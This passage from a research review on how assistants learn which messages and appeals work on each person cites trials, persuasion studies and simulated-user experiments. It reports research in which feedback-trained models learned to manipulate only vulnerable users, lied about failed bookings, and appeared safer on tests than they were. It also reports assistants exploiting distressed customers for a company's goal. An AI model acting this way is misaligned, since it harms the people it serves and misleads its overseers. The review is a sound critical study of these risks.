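Part of the gain may have come from better spacing. The part of the system that planned the next check cut the share of notifications arriving within 20 minutes of the previous one by 36%. A fixed minimum gap for everyone might have achieved some of the same benefit, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare the system with a longer one. (The system did include a minimum gap of some minutes as a safeguard.)

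The field trials showed that early gains can disappear. A version that learned directly from the rewards in past records did well at first, but its advantage later fell almost to zero. The final version, which also estimated the rewards that better decisions would have produced, kept its advantage, so a shorter test might have favoured the wrong version.

All three companies trained shared models or rules that used information about each user. Their results are therefore evidence that better rules for responding to people's recent behaviour help, but provide little evidence about whether a separate model of each person would. The companies measured success mainly by whether people came back. Twitter's researchers note that people may open a notification without getting any value from it.

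### Assistants without an agreed outcome

*When Should the Agent Speak?* (Tao An, 2026) surveys research on always-on assistants, such as those in smart glasses. An argues that evaluation is the field's main obstacle. Developers of health apps can randomise each decision and judge it by a validated proximal outcome, but general assistants have no equivalent, so their developers have no shared reward for training them.

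This is true for only some of the messages Maya's assistant sends. A random holdout would work for bookings such as her flight, because the assistant can see whether she settled each one in time. But it may also remind her to call her sister, warn her about rain or suggest a reply to a difficult email. HeartSteps could measure the effect of every prompt in steps, and Oralytics in seconds of brushing, but these messages have no comparable common measure. Even Oralytics, with a sensor in the toothbrush, needed an extra term to account for the burden of its prompts.

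Researchers have instead built test sets with known answers. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) points out that these sets typically mark a single moment as the right one to speak, often in artificial conversations. They leave out cases where several moments would be suitable, or where people disagree about whether the assistant should speak.

One paper proposes a test set with an explicit penalty for interrupting people, and applies its scoring method to 131.5 hours of labels. The scores distinguished between several simple policies for when to speak. To find out whether the higher-scoring policies also serve people better, researchers would have to try them on users and measure the results, which again requires an outcome they can agree on.

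## Field trials of learning which appeal works

When the assistant asks Maya about her seat, it can mention that travel experts advise confirming early, that few seats are left, or that most passengers on the flight have already chosen. Each of these reasons to answer the same question is called an *appeal*. Since about 2011, researchers have run field trials of systems that learn which appeals work on each person.

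### Persuasion profiles

A *persuasion profile* is a set of running estimates of how one person responds to different appeals. It is the part of the effectiveness model that deals with persuasive wording. Much of the research uses six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: people tend to return favours, value what is scarce, trust experts, stick to what they have said, do what others do, and agree with people they like.

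Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, give the example of a screen that asks visitors to use a revolving door, which keeps heat in, instead of the sliding door beside it. A camera recognises each visitor and records which door she takes. The system estimates the chance that an appeal will work on her as

estimate = (k + Mμ) / (n + M)

Here μ is the appeal's average success rate with other people, k is the number of times it has worked on this visitor, and n is the number of times she has seen it. M is the number of imaginary messages, as in the starting estimates for Maya. If expert advice works on 70% of visitors and M is 10, the estimate for a visitor starts at 70% and falls to 50% after she has followed the advice on three of ten visits. The system chooses the next appeal by Thompson sampling, so it still tries the other appeals.

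### Reminders to upload activity data

Kaptein and van Halteren tested persuasion profiles on 1,129 users of a commercial service that promotes exercise. Users wore a motion sensor and had to connect it to a computer to get feedback. The service emailed users after three days without an upload and again after six. In the first half of 2011, the researchers randomly assigned new users to one of four groups.

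The first group got the standard reminder, with no appeal. The second got one of two reminders that cited experts, such as "Experienced coaches recommend frequent uploads of your activity data." In a pretest with 80 people, this appeal was rated the most motivating. The third group got a random choice of expert advice, scarcity, what other users do, or no appeal. The fourth got whichever of these the system chose based on the person's profile.

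The trial counted a reminder as successful if the person uploaded data within 24 hours of opening it. A small image in each email let the system record when someone opened it, so an unopened email did not count against its appeal. This avoids one of the problems with Maya's silence. But some people would have uploaded their data without a reminder, and because every group got reminders, the trial cannot show how much the reminders helped.

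The last column of the table shows what a 30% success rate would fall to after ten more reminders, using the rates of decline that Kaptein and van Halteren estimated. It leaves out a separate decline as people spent longer with the service.

| Group | Reminders that succeeded | People who stopped uploading | Success rate ten reminders after 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.5% | 25.1% | 20% |
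| Expert advice | 24.2% | 26.0% | 19% |
| Random appeal | 25.6% | 20.8% | 23% |
| Learned appeal | 26.3% | 18.9% | 27% |

The standard reminder had the highest overall success rate and the appeal that people had rated most motivating had the lowest, but the differences between groups could easily have been due to chance. Learning helped only over successive reminders, with success declining significantly more slowly in the learned group than in the standard and expert groups. The learned group's advantage over the random group was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

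Variety may explain much of the benefit. The standard group kept getting the same email and the expert group alternated between two, while the other two groups saw several kinds of appeal. About 20% of people in the groups with more variety stopped uploading, compared with about 26% in the standard and expert groups. Habituation to repeated emails would produce this pattern even if nobody had a favourite appeal.

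The learned group's emails were probably also quite random. The system's starting estimates, between 39% and 52%, were too high, and it gave them only about as much weight as one and a half messages. One failure cut the estimate for expert advice from 52% to 31%, below the starting estimates for the other appeals. Since about three in four reminders failed, the system would have kept switching between appeals in the early weeks. Each person received about nine reminders, roughly two per kind of appeal, which is very little evidence for a personal profile.

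The effect of each appeal did vary from person to person, though. Kaptein and van Halteren's model fitted the data significantly better when it allowed for this. With more messages, a system might have been able to use those differences.

### Questionnaires and online shops

Kaptein had already tried the method in an online shop. *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting* (Kaptein, 2011) reports that the shop earned more with a system that learned persuasion profiles than with one that did not adapt. *Automated adaptive selling* (Kaptein, McFarland and Parvinen, 2018) later reported three field studies in which adapting the sales message to each customer significantly increased clicks. Both papers are evidence that learning can benefit the seller, but a customer who bought something because it seemed scarce may still have regretted it.

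A system can also build a person's profile by asking them questions. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (2015) presents three case studies of persuasive systems in use and distinguishes *explicit* profiles, which come from questionnaires, from *implicit* ones, which come from behaviour. An explicit profile is available before the first message, so it avoids weeks of trial and error, but it is accurate only if people's answers match how they behave.

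*Adaptive persuasive systems* (2012) tested explicit profiles in a trial aimed at reducing snacking. People answered a questionnaire about their susceptibility to different appeals, then kept a food diary for two weeks. In the second week they received a daily text message. Some got the appeal that suited them best according to the questionnaire, others the one that suited them worst, and the rest a random one. Among the 73 people analysed, well-matched messages reduced snacking more than random or badly matched ones.

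Mayer, Thiesse and Fleisch (2014), in *Persuasive Messages*, reanalysed the data with a stricter minimum number of diary entries per person, which left 55 people. Well-matched and random messages both worked significantly better than badly matched ones, but did not differ significantly from each other. With about 18 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit of well-matched messages over random ones. Still, the result suggests that avoiding a bad appeal, which is easier to learn, may matter more than finding the best one.

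### A coach that learned from successive responses

Some appeals matter mainly for what they make possible later. Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2022), in *Addressing people’s current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm*, give the example of a woman who has no running shoes. Telling her where to buy some may not lead to any exercise this week, but it makes later encouragement to run more useful.

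In one field trial, more than 500 people had five sessions with a text-based virtual coach. In each session, the coach suggested a small task to prepare for quitting smoking or becoming more active. It then either appealed to experts, to other people or to the person's own commitments, helped the person make a plan, or added nothing. At the next session, two to five days later, the person rated how much effort they had put into the task from 0 to 10. The coach's reward was positive if the effort was above average and negative if it was below.

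The coach chose at random in the first two sessions. After that, it used one of four methods:

| Method | How the coach chose |
|---|---|
| 1 | What had worked best on average |
| 2 | What had worked best for people with similar current motivation, ability and opportunity |
| 3 | As in 2, but also counting the effect on later sessions |
| 4 | As in 3, but giving more weight to people with similar lasting traits |

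Albers and colleagues found that the more elaborate methods tended to work better, especially in later sessions and for people who thought the tasks were useful. They relied on people's own reports of their effort, which a persuasive coach might also inflate.

The best choices for smoking tasks often differed from those for exercise tasks, although both kinds of task were meant to help the same people quit smoking. If profiles transfer poorly between such similar purposes, the assistant may learn little from Maya's responses to flight messages about how to encourage her to run.

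### Personalised arguments from language models

Language models can write a new argument for each person instead of choosing from a short list. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political question online, against either another person or OpenAI's model GPT-4. The researchers gave some opponents the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent afterwards were 81% higher than when they debated a person who lacked it.

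The original paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The estimated odds of persuasion were 49% higher with the information, but the plausible range runs from 3% lower to 128% higher, so personalisation may have helped a lot or not at all.

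*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study and gives a more precise answer. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part in its experiments, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. The conversations moved people's opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method of personalising added more than one point. The models had access to people's initial opinions and the reasons for them, and in some versions also to nine personal details such as age and party.

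Two methods other than personalization had larger effects. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. The other used a *reward model*, a second model that rates replies. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. The system wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest rating. This added 2.3 points for two open models, but only about 0.6 for commercial ones.

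Learning from responses made these models more persuasive, but mainly because they learned what works on people in general. In the field trials of brushing prompts and phone calls, shared data also helped more than individual records.

Smaller studies disagree about personalisation. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that ChatGPT could write effective messages tailored to people's psychological traits in marketing, politics and health. But the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a political experiment in which messages tailored to up to nine attributes did no better than one good general message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations beat general ones in one of two studies, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worst in both. As in the snacking trial, tailoring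 a message to a mistaken profile can therefore work less well than not tailoring it at all.

Most of these experiments tested tailoring from a profile, not learning from one person's successive responses. A system that only tailors may guess from Maya's age and job that she trusts experts, and will keep citing experts however often she ignores them, whereas a system that learns would detect this after a few messages. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most research used one-off encounters, and that only one study it reviewed explicitly personalised the messages. The small effect of personal details in Hackenburg and colleagues' study therefore doesn't show how persuasive a model might become after a year of messages to the same person.

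A general measure of how easily people are persuaded would not fill the gap. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a standard questionnaire of this kind predicted only weakly and inconsistently who would be persuaded within each of three experiments. When the researchers combined the experiments, the persuader's success rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in score.

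### Learning to get around a person's judgement

One objection is that a system that learns which appeals work on a person also learns how to bypass her judgement. A false warning about losing a seat would pressure almost anyone, but an assistant with a profile of Maya could also find her particular weaknesses, such as a tendency to give in when she feels left out.

Two features of persuasion profiles make the problem worse. First, a profile describes only the means of persuasion. Kaptein and van Halteren note that the same principle can support many requests, so a company could take a profile it built to encourage exercise and use it to sell insurance. Results from Albers and colleagues suggest that the profile might work badly for the new purpose, but someone could still try. Second, the method may work better when people don't know about it, which gives whoever uses it a reason not to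 disclose it.

One reply is that the same procedure also finds clearer wording and better times to send messages. Suppose the assistant learns that Maya replies more often when the first line gives the flight number and the deadline. It has learned what moves her, and its messages now make it easier for her to use her own judgement. Forbidding all learning of this kind would leave her with worse messages.

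The reply is right about the procedure, but response rates alone can't be used to distinguish clearer wording from pressure. It would be more useful to test whether the message would still work if Maya knew why the assistant had chosen it. She probably wouldn't be bothered by "I put the deadline first because you asked about it last time," but she probably would be by "I mentioned the other passengers because you tend to follow the crowd."

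Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude contains a similar test: if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. It tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also says people should return to Claude because it is of real value to them, not out of compulsion.

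OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. When it announced an earlier version, OpenAI said developers and users could override most of the guidelines, within limits set by rules that apply everywhere. One of those rules, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, bans helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. That rule would not stop an assistant from using Maya's weak points to sell her legroom, but in the same version OpenAI also told models not to steer users towards an agenda of their own, including by psychological manipulation.

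Rules for a model's behaviour may also miss the part of a system that does the learning. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model only chose among finished replies. Maya's assistant could likewise use a language model to write ten messages that both companies' rules allow, and a separate bandit algorithm to learn which of them she finds hardest to resist. To prevent this, the rules would have to cover how the system chooses messages and what it counts as success.

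### Does disclosure help?

One remedy is to tell people what the system is doing. *Means based adaptive persuasive systems* (2011) reports two experiments on how people respond to persuasive requests. Disclosing the intention to persuade could reduce compliance, while letting people help choose the strategy could increase it. In the experiments, one well-chosen appeal also worked better than several at once.

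The drop in compliance suggests that disclosure gives people a chance to resist, but it doesn't show that they resist the right messages. Someone who learns that a reminder is meant to persuade her may ignore it even when it is useful.

Disclosure may also change what people think of a system more than it changes the system's influence. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size after each turn, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

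| | Without body data | With body data |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness before disclosure, from 1 to 7 | 2.33 | 3.75 |
| Conversations that moved people towards the chatbot's view | 26% | 53% |

After the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and the advantage of using body data shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. But Wei and colleagues found no clear change in how much the data helped the chatbot shift people's opinions. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice could also explain the lower ratings, and 24 people are too few to rule out a real change in influence.

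It is also uncertain whether the body data mattered. Only the chatbot that received the data was told to read the person's state and adapt to it, and those instructions could have had some effect by themselves. That chatbot also asked fewer questions, which may have made it seem more confident. A third version with the same instructions but made-up data would help separate these explanations.

Even when participants knew all about the sensing, they could not tell which sentences the chatbot had adapted, or how. Maya would have the same problem with a notice in her settings that "messages may be personalised". A short reason attached to each message would be more useful, because she could judge it while deciding whether to respond.

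### Honest appeals and a choice of appeals

Another remedy is to allow only honest appeals. This would rule out telling Maya that she may lose a seat that is in fact safe. Honest appeals might be nearly as persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

But training a system to persuade can make it less honest, even if no one asks for that. In the same study, the reward model that made the open models more persuasive also reduced the share of accurate claims by about two percentage points. Systems using the most persuasive combinations of methods made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and about 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A designer who wants honest messages therefore has to check them after the system has learned, as well as when writing the first versions.

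Honesty is not enough either. Most passengers may have kept their new seats, but this doesn't help Maya if her hotel booking depends on arriving earlier. If the assistant mentions the other passengers because she tends to copy people, it is using a true statement to distract her from her own reasons. Expertise may not protect people from skilful arguments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people with expertise in physics, logic or probability were no better than others at resisting persuasion in their field.

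A stricter rule would allow only appeals that are true and relevant to the decision. The system could mention a real shortage of seats if Maya might want a different seat, or an airline's advice if it concerned her connection. Someone still has to judge what is relevant, and a system can mislead by choosing which relevant facts to mention. If it learned that Maya stops looking for alternatives when it stresses the cost of changing, it could stress that cost every time without saying anything false.

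Letting people choose takes some of this power away from the system. Maya could ask for the deadline and the cost of each option, and tell the assistant never to mention what other passengers do. The permission record would store that refusal and could also limit the profile to travel messages. The weak transfer between smoking and exercise tasks suggests that the assistant would lose little from this limit. The 2011 experiments suggest that choosing might also make her more likely to respond. That would be good for her travel decisions, but a company could offer the same choice just to sell more.

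## Tests of language model assistants on chat logs and simulated users

Maya's responses to her assistant are far too few to train a language model, and trials with many people are expensive, so researchers use two cheaper sources of responses. Chat logs record what people wrote after a model answered them. Simulated users are language models that play people and can respond to as many messages as a researcher can pay for.

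### Where the assistant keeps what it learns

The simplest way for an assistant to store what it learns about a person is a written profile, such as "prefers short messages with the deadline first", that it reads before it writes. Maya could also read and correct the profile. *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an email-writing tool that lets people save a tone or strategy that worked and reuse it. In a test with 16 people, this cut the time they spent setting up later emails by 58.5%. But the tool learned from the writers' own edits, not from how recipients replied.

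Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it reads and writes. Developers find how these differ between text a user wants and text she has rejected, then shift them towards those for the wanted text whenever the model writes to her. Maya couldn't interpret the stored differences, but deleting them would restore the original model.

Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training and uses for every answer. Companies normally use the same weights for many people, so what a model learns from one user's chats can affect its answers to everyone else. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small volume of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread false information.

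### What people write after an answer

If Maya asks for a list of later flights and then writes, "With arrival times, please," her follow-up shows that the first answer left something out. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such comments in two public collections. WildChat contains conversations that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models, and LMSYS comes from a website where people compare models.

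The researchers read 109 conversations and marked each message that gave feedback on an earlier answer, including messages that just rephrased the request. Praise was rare, but in the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages gave feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards.

Language models find fewer of these comments. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort the messages in WildChat, and it classed about 36% of follow-ups as new attempts with feedback. Missed comments may explain part of the gap, though GPT-4o's categories were also narrower, and the conversations that Liu and colleagues read were longer than average. When Liu and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, flag comments in their conversations, it missed nearly two-thirds of the comments, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged weren't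 comments.

Praise is also a poor guide to what a model should do. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many of those requests came from people who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did.

Liu and colleagues therefore focused on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to the original requests, with or without showing it the user's complaint, and trained two weaker models, Vicuna and Mistral, on these answers. The table shows scores after training on WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by researchers, and WildBench has longer requests from real users.

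| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Much of the improvement over no training came from copying a stronger model. Showing that model the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the long ones. With LMSYS data, the benefit on short questions was small or absent, and the harm on long ones remained. Liu and colleagues suggest that the WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. Maya might have the same trouble with an assistant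 that kept adding arrival times after she had asked for a one-line answer.

### Training on comments and profiles together

Jin and colleagues got better results by combining a written profile with retraining. Their system summarises each user's past chats in a profile. An open model from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B, then uses the user's comment to rewrite the answer that prompted it. A reward model discards any rewrite that it scores below the original. Training on the remaining pairs maximises

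log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the rewrite and y⁻ the original answer. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, given the conversation and the user's profile, and π₀ is the same probability before training. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model responds to the difference. The expression grows as the model shifts probability from the original answer to the rewrite. Because the profile is part of the input, the model can learn to answer different people differently with one set of weights.

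In a variant that needs no comments, the model writes 64 answers to a request, and the reward model picks the best and worst for someone with that profile.

For the main test, Jin and colleagues held back the last five conversations of 100 users. Another model, OpenAI's o3, compared each new answer with the one ChatGPT had originally given. The table shows how often the new answer won when the model could also read a profile of the user.

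| Training | Suited the user better | Better overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 31.3% |
| Rewrites made without the user's comment | 54.6% | 47.3% |
| Rewrites made with the user's comment | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Best of 64 answers for people in general | 54.2% | 48.4% |
| Best of 64 answers for the user's profile | 62.3% | 52.5% |

Rewriting without the comment raised the overall figure by 16 points, and the comment added about 8 more. The filter mattered more than the comment, since training on rewrites without the filter gained only 2.5 points instead of about 23. Much of the gain therefore depended on the reward model's judgement. Jin and colleagues count feedback that departs from common expectations as noise, so such a filter might also remove sincere but unusual wishes. That would be a real loss if the title of a later paper, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can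 not Detect* (2026), is correct.

Another weakness of the training data is that it pairs users' comments with answers they never saw. The users were commenting on ChatGPT's answers, which Jin and colleagues replaced with answers from Llama. In a separate check, ten people preferred the trained models' answers to the untrained model's about 73% of the time, but they were judging other people's chats.

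The user wrote first in all these chats, so the logs are evidence of what people want in an answer, but not of whether they would welcome a message they hadn't asked for. Researchers also can't tell from the logs whether someone who stopped writing was satisfied or had given up.

### A thousand simulated people

Simulated users can judge messages they did not request. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, GPT-4.1 played 1,000 invented American adults, whose backgrounds came from a collection based on census statistics, and wrote a week of activities for each. At moments when help might be useful, an assistant made a proposal, and the simulated person judged whether it was appropriate and described what they would have preferred.

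This produced about 100,000 examples, which the researchers used to train a model small enough to run on a phone. The model learned to write suitable messages and to recognise which of five kinds of preference applied: when to write, which subjects matter, how much to do without asking, how to word a message, and how to adapt to the setting.

The assistant then adapts to its own user by activation steering. After each message, the user can accept, reject or ignore it, rate each kind of preference from 1 to 5, and add a comment. The assistant changes its activations h to

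h′ = h + Σ αₖvₖ

For each kind of preference k, vₖ is the average activation for the user's descriptions of what she wants minus the average for messages she rejected or ignored. The strength αₖ rises with negative feedback and fades when nothing recent supports it.

The next table shows how often the assistant made the right choice between speaking and staying silent, according to the simulated users.

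| Assistant | Right choice |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 14% |
| Trained on suitable messages only | 39% |
| Trained on the five kinds of preference too | 82% |
| The same, plus steering | 88% |
| The same, plus retraining on user feedback | 90% |

Most of the improvement came from training that all users shared. In situations outside the training data, the extra gain from steering could have been due to chance.

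The results also depended heavily on which model played the users. The researchers tested the same assistant with three.

| Model playing the users | Right choice | Average rating of messages, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 0.62 |

GPT-4.1 had also produced the training data, so the 88% partly measures how well the assistant had learned to match GPT-4.1's judgments of what counts as a good moment. The researchers therefore use such scores to compare methods, not to estimate quality for real users.

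Thirty-four people also took part in a study. In the first part, they read short illustrated stories and chose between a personalised message and an ordinary one. They preferred the personalised message 62% of the time. But it had been personalised for an invented person whose history they hadn't seen, so their choices cannot show that the assistant suited the participants themselves.

In the second part, the same people responded to ten messages each. One group's assistant adapted to their feedback, another's didn't, and the third's adapted every other time. Those with the adapting assistant gave higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction. Each group had only about eleven people, so the researchers treat this result as descriptive.

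The assistant counts an ignored message as a rejection, which the researchers call a practical approximation. If Maya had asked for shorter messages and then missed one at midday, the assistant might shorten the next one further, even though the problem was the channel it was sent through.

### Preferences about how an assistant works

People also differ in how they like an assistant to carry out a task. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines 31 of these preferences, such as wanting to confirm every step or to give all the details at the start. GPT-4.1 played a user with one of these preferences, with instructions to show the preference through behaviour and never state it.

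Four models from 2025 worked for these users on 283 tasks in each of two conditions. In one, the models received an earlier conversation and were told to infer the user's preferences from it. In the other, they received general instructions and no history. The same four models then acted as judges. With the earlier conversation, the average score for matching the user's preference rose from 3.28 to 3.88 on a scale from 1 to 5, and ratings of the user's experience rose by 7.6%. Gemini 3 Flash improved most in matching preferences, by 32%, and Kimi K2 least, by 4%. The models generally improved more on how much of their work to show than on how much initiative to take, though initiative matters more for an assistant that writes first.

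Only the models with a history were told to look for preferences, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the history from that of the instruction. Giving some models the same instruction with a different user's history would show how much the right history adds. Five volunteers also rated 20 of the conversations as a check on the judges. Their scores correlated moderately to strongly with the judges' scores (0.52 to 0.78, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

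### Whether help is needed and whether it will be accepted

Maya may need help with her flight and still turn it down because she is about to give a talk. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, therefore estimate two probabilities: that the user needs help, and that she would accept it if the system offered. The system speaks if

p(accept) ≥ C₁ / (C₁ + p(need) × C₂)

C₁ is the penalty for an unwanted offer and C₂ is the penalty for failing to help. This threshold is Horvitz's, with the benefit multiplied by the probability that help is needed. In Maya's earlier example, C₁ is 2 and C₂ is 3. If she certainly needs help, the probability that she accepts must be at least 0.4 for the system to offer it. The threshold rises to 0.57 if the chance that she needs help is one half, and to 0.77 if it is one fifth. When the estimated probability of acceptance is close to the threshold, the system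 reasons for longer before it decides.

Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on 233 recorded sequences of events from coding, writing and daily life. GPT-4o caught 98% of the moments when help was wanted, but 52% of its offers were unwanted. PRISM caught 99%, and 23% of its offers were unwanted. DeepSeek-R1, the larger model used to train PRISM, caught 98%, and 28% of its offers were unwanted.

DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the three models that decided by majority vote which offers were wanted, so PRISM might have learned those models' preferences. But PRISM kept a similar lead when human evaluators judged the offers, with 26% unwanted compared with 30%.

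The variable threshold helps only if the probabilities are accurate. In a test of thresholds alone, a fixed threshold of 0.5 caught 92% of the right moments, and 28% of its offers were unwanted. The threshold that varied with need caught 72%, and 32% of its offers were unwanted, which Fu and colleagues attribute to poor estimates of need. Nobody in the recordings received these offers either, so "accepted" means that a judge thought the person would have said yes.

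### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Training on approval is riskier than training on a judge's view of the right moment, because a system can earn approval by influencing the person who gives it. Earlier simulations had shown recommenders shifting people's preferences in this way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that a language model can learn to manipulate only the users on whom manipulation works (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*).

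The experiments started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training. Other language models played users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each round of training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the next round used new conversations.

| Conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user tempted by something harmful | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
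| A booking that fails because of an error | Claim that it succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user unsure about a harmful step | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A political question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In these first experiments, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the conversations about temptation so that only 2% of users did. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

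The model could identify the vulnerable users from background text about each user. This text suggested that the vulnerable 2% were gullible or depended on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Encouraging everyone would have displeased 98% of users, and encouraging nobody would have lost the approval of the other 2%. Treating the two groups differently got the most approval, so training favoured it, though nobody had told the model to look for vulnerable people. The result also held when the text didn't describe these users as gullible. A model could use any detail that reliably goes with a certain kind of feedback in the same way, just as an assistant could use Maya's calendar to learn when she answers.

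The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which made the model look safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged people from travelling, for example by mentioning the weather, a tactic the filter was less likely to catch.

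Standard tests for flattery and toxic language missed most of the problem. The model scored the same on these tests as before training when only 2% of users were vulnerable. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users because an experiment with real ones would have been very expensive and might have raised ethical problems. They concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic, but argue that the risk exists as long as a small minority of people give feedback like this. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human evaluators' feedback taught models to persuade the evaluators that wrong answers were right.

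More recent models can target vulnerable people without any such training. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) found that 14 of 15 assistants pursued a goal set by the company deploying them, such as selling a more expensive option. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, pushed the company's goal in at most 2.1% of replies. When the goal was stated openly, nine open models exploited customers who mentioned distress 6.7 percentage points more often than similar customers who didn't. For customers short of money, the difference was 10.4 points. The models exploited customers who knew little about the product slightly less often.

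### How far simulated users resemble real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same service agent. The models tended to give all their details at once and to sound alike. When the agent made a mistake, the models quietly tried something else, while people were more likely to push back. The agent succeeded more often with the models than with people, and the models rated it more highly. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to people, the best model scored 76, while groups of people compared with each other scored 93. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites other comparisons in which simulated users gave poor estimates of an agent's performance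 and obscured differences between demographic groups.

Data from real people can make simulated users more useful. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, then tested the copies with 283 people. After training with a model that had only been told to play a user, the assistant beat its original version 51% of the time, no better than chance. After training with a model that had learned from real users' messages in WildChat, it won 58% of the time. In automated tests, giving the role-playing model a range of personalities closed only part of the gap.

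But in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, four models trained to imitate people scored lower than the best general models. Imitation probably works best in situations like those in the training data. For an assistant that writes first, the most relevant training data would be records of how people respond to unrequested messages, which WildChat doesn't contain.

The simulated users in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* could ignore a message, but only after the model playing them had read it. The simulation could not reproduce Maya's midday silence, when she had closed work chat and never saw the question. An assistant trained there would have no reason to learn to try another channel.

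Simulated users also show little sign of tiring. The same researchers extended their simulation to 500 messages per person and found no lasting decline in ratings, whereas the HeartSteps suggestions lost most of their effect within weeks. The measures differ, but messages don't interrupt a simulated user's day as they do a real person's. A designer can set the rate at which simulated users lose patience or change their minds, as Mintz and colleagues did for habituation, but the results then depend on that rate. Zhou's and Suh's experiments with real people can't be used to estimate it, because the participants had agreed to respond and did so in short sessions. A better test would fit a simulated user to each person's first month with an assistant, then check whether it predicts who has stopped answering by the sixth month.

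## Deployed assistants and what their users report

Companies publish little about how their assistants learn from real users' responses, so most of the evidence comes from one well-documented failure, a few interview studies and early reviews. The failure involved ChatGPT's replies to users rather than messages it sent first, but it is the clearest example of a feedback loop in a released product.

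### The GPT-4o update

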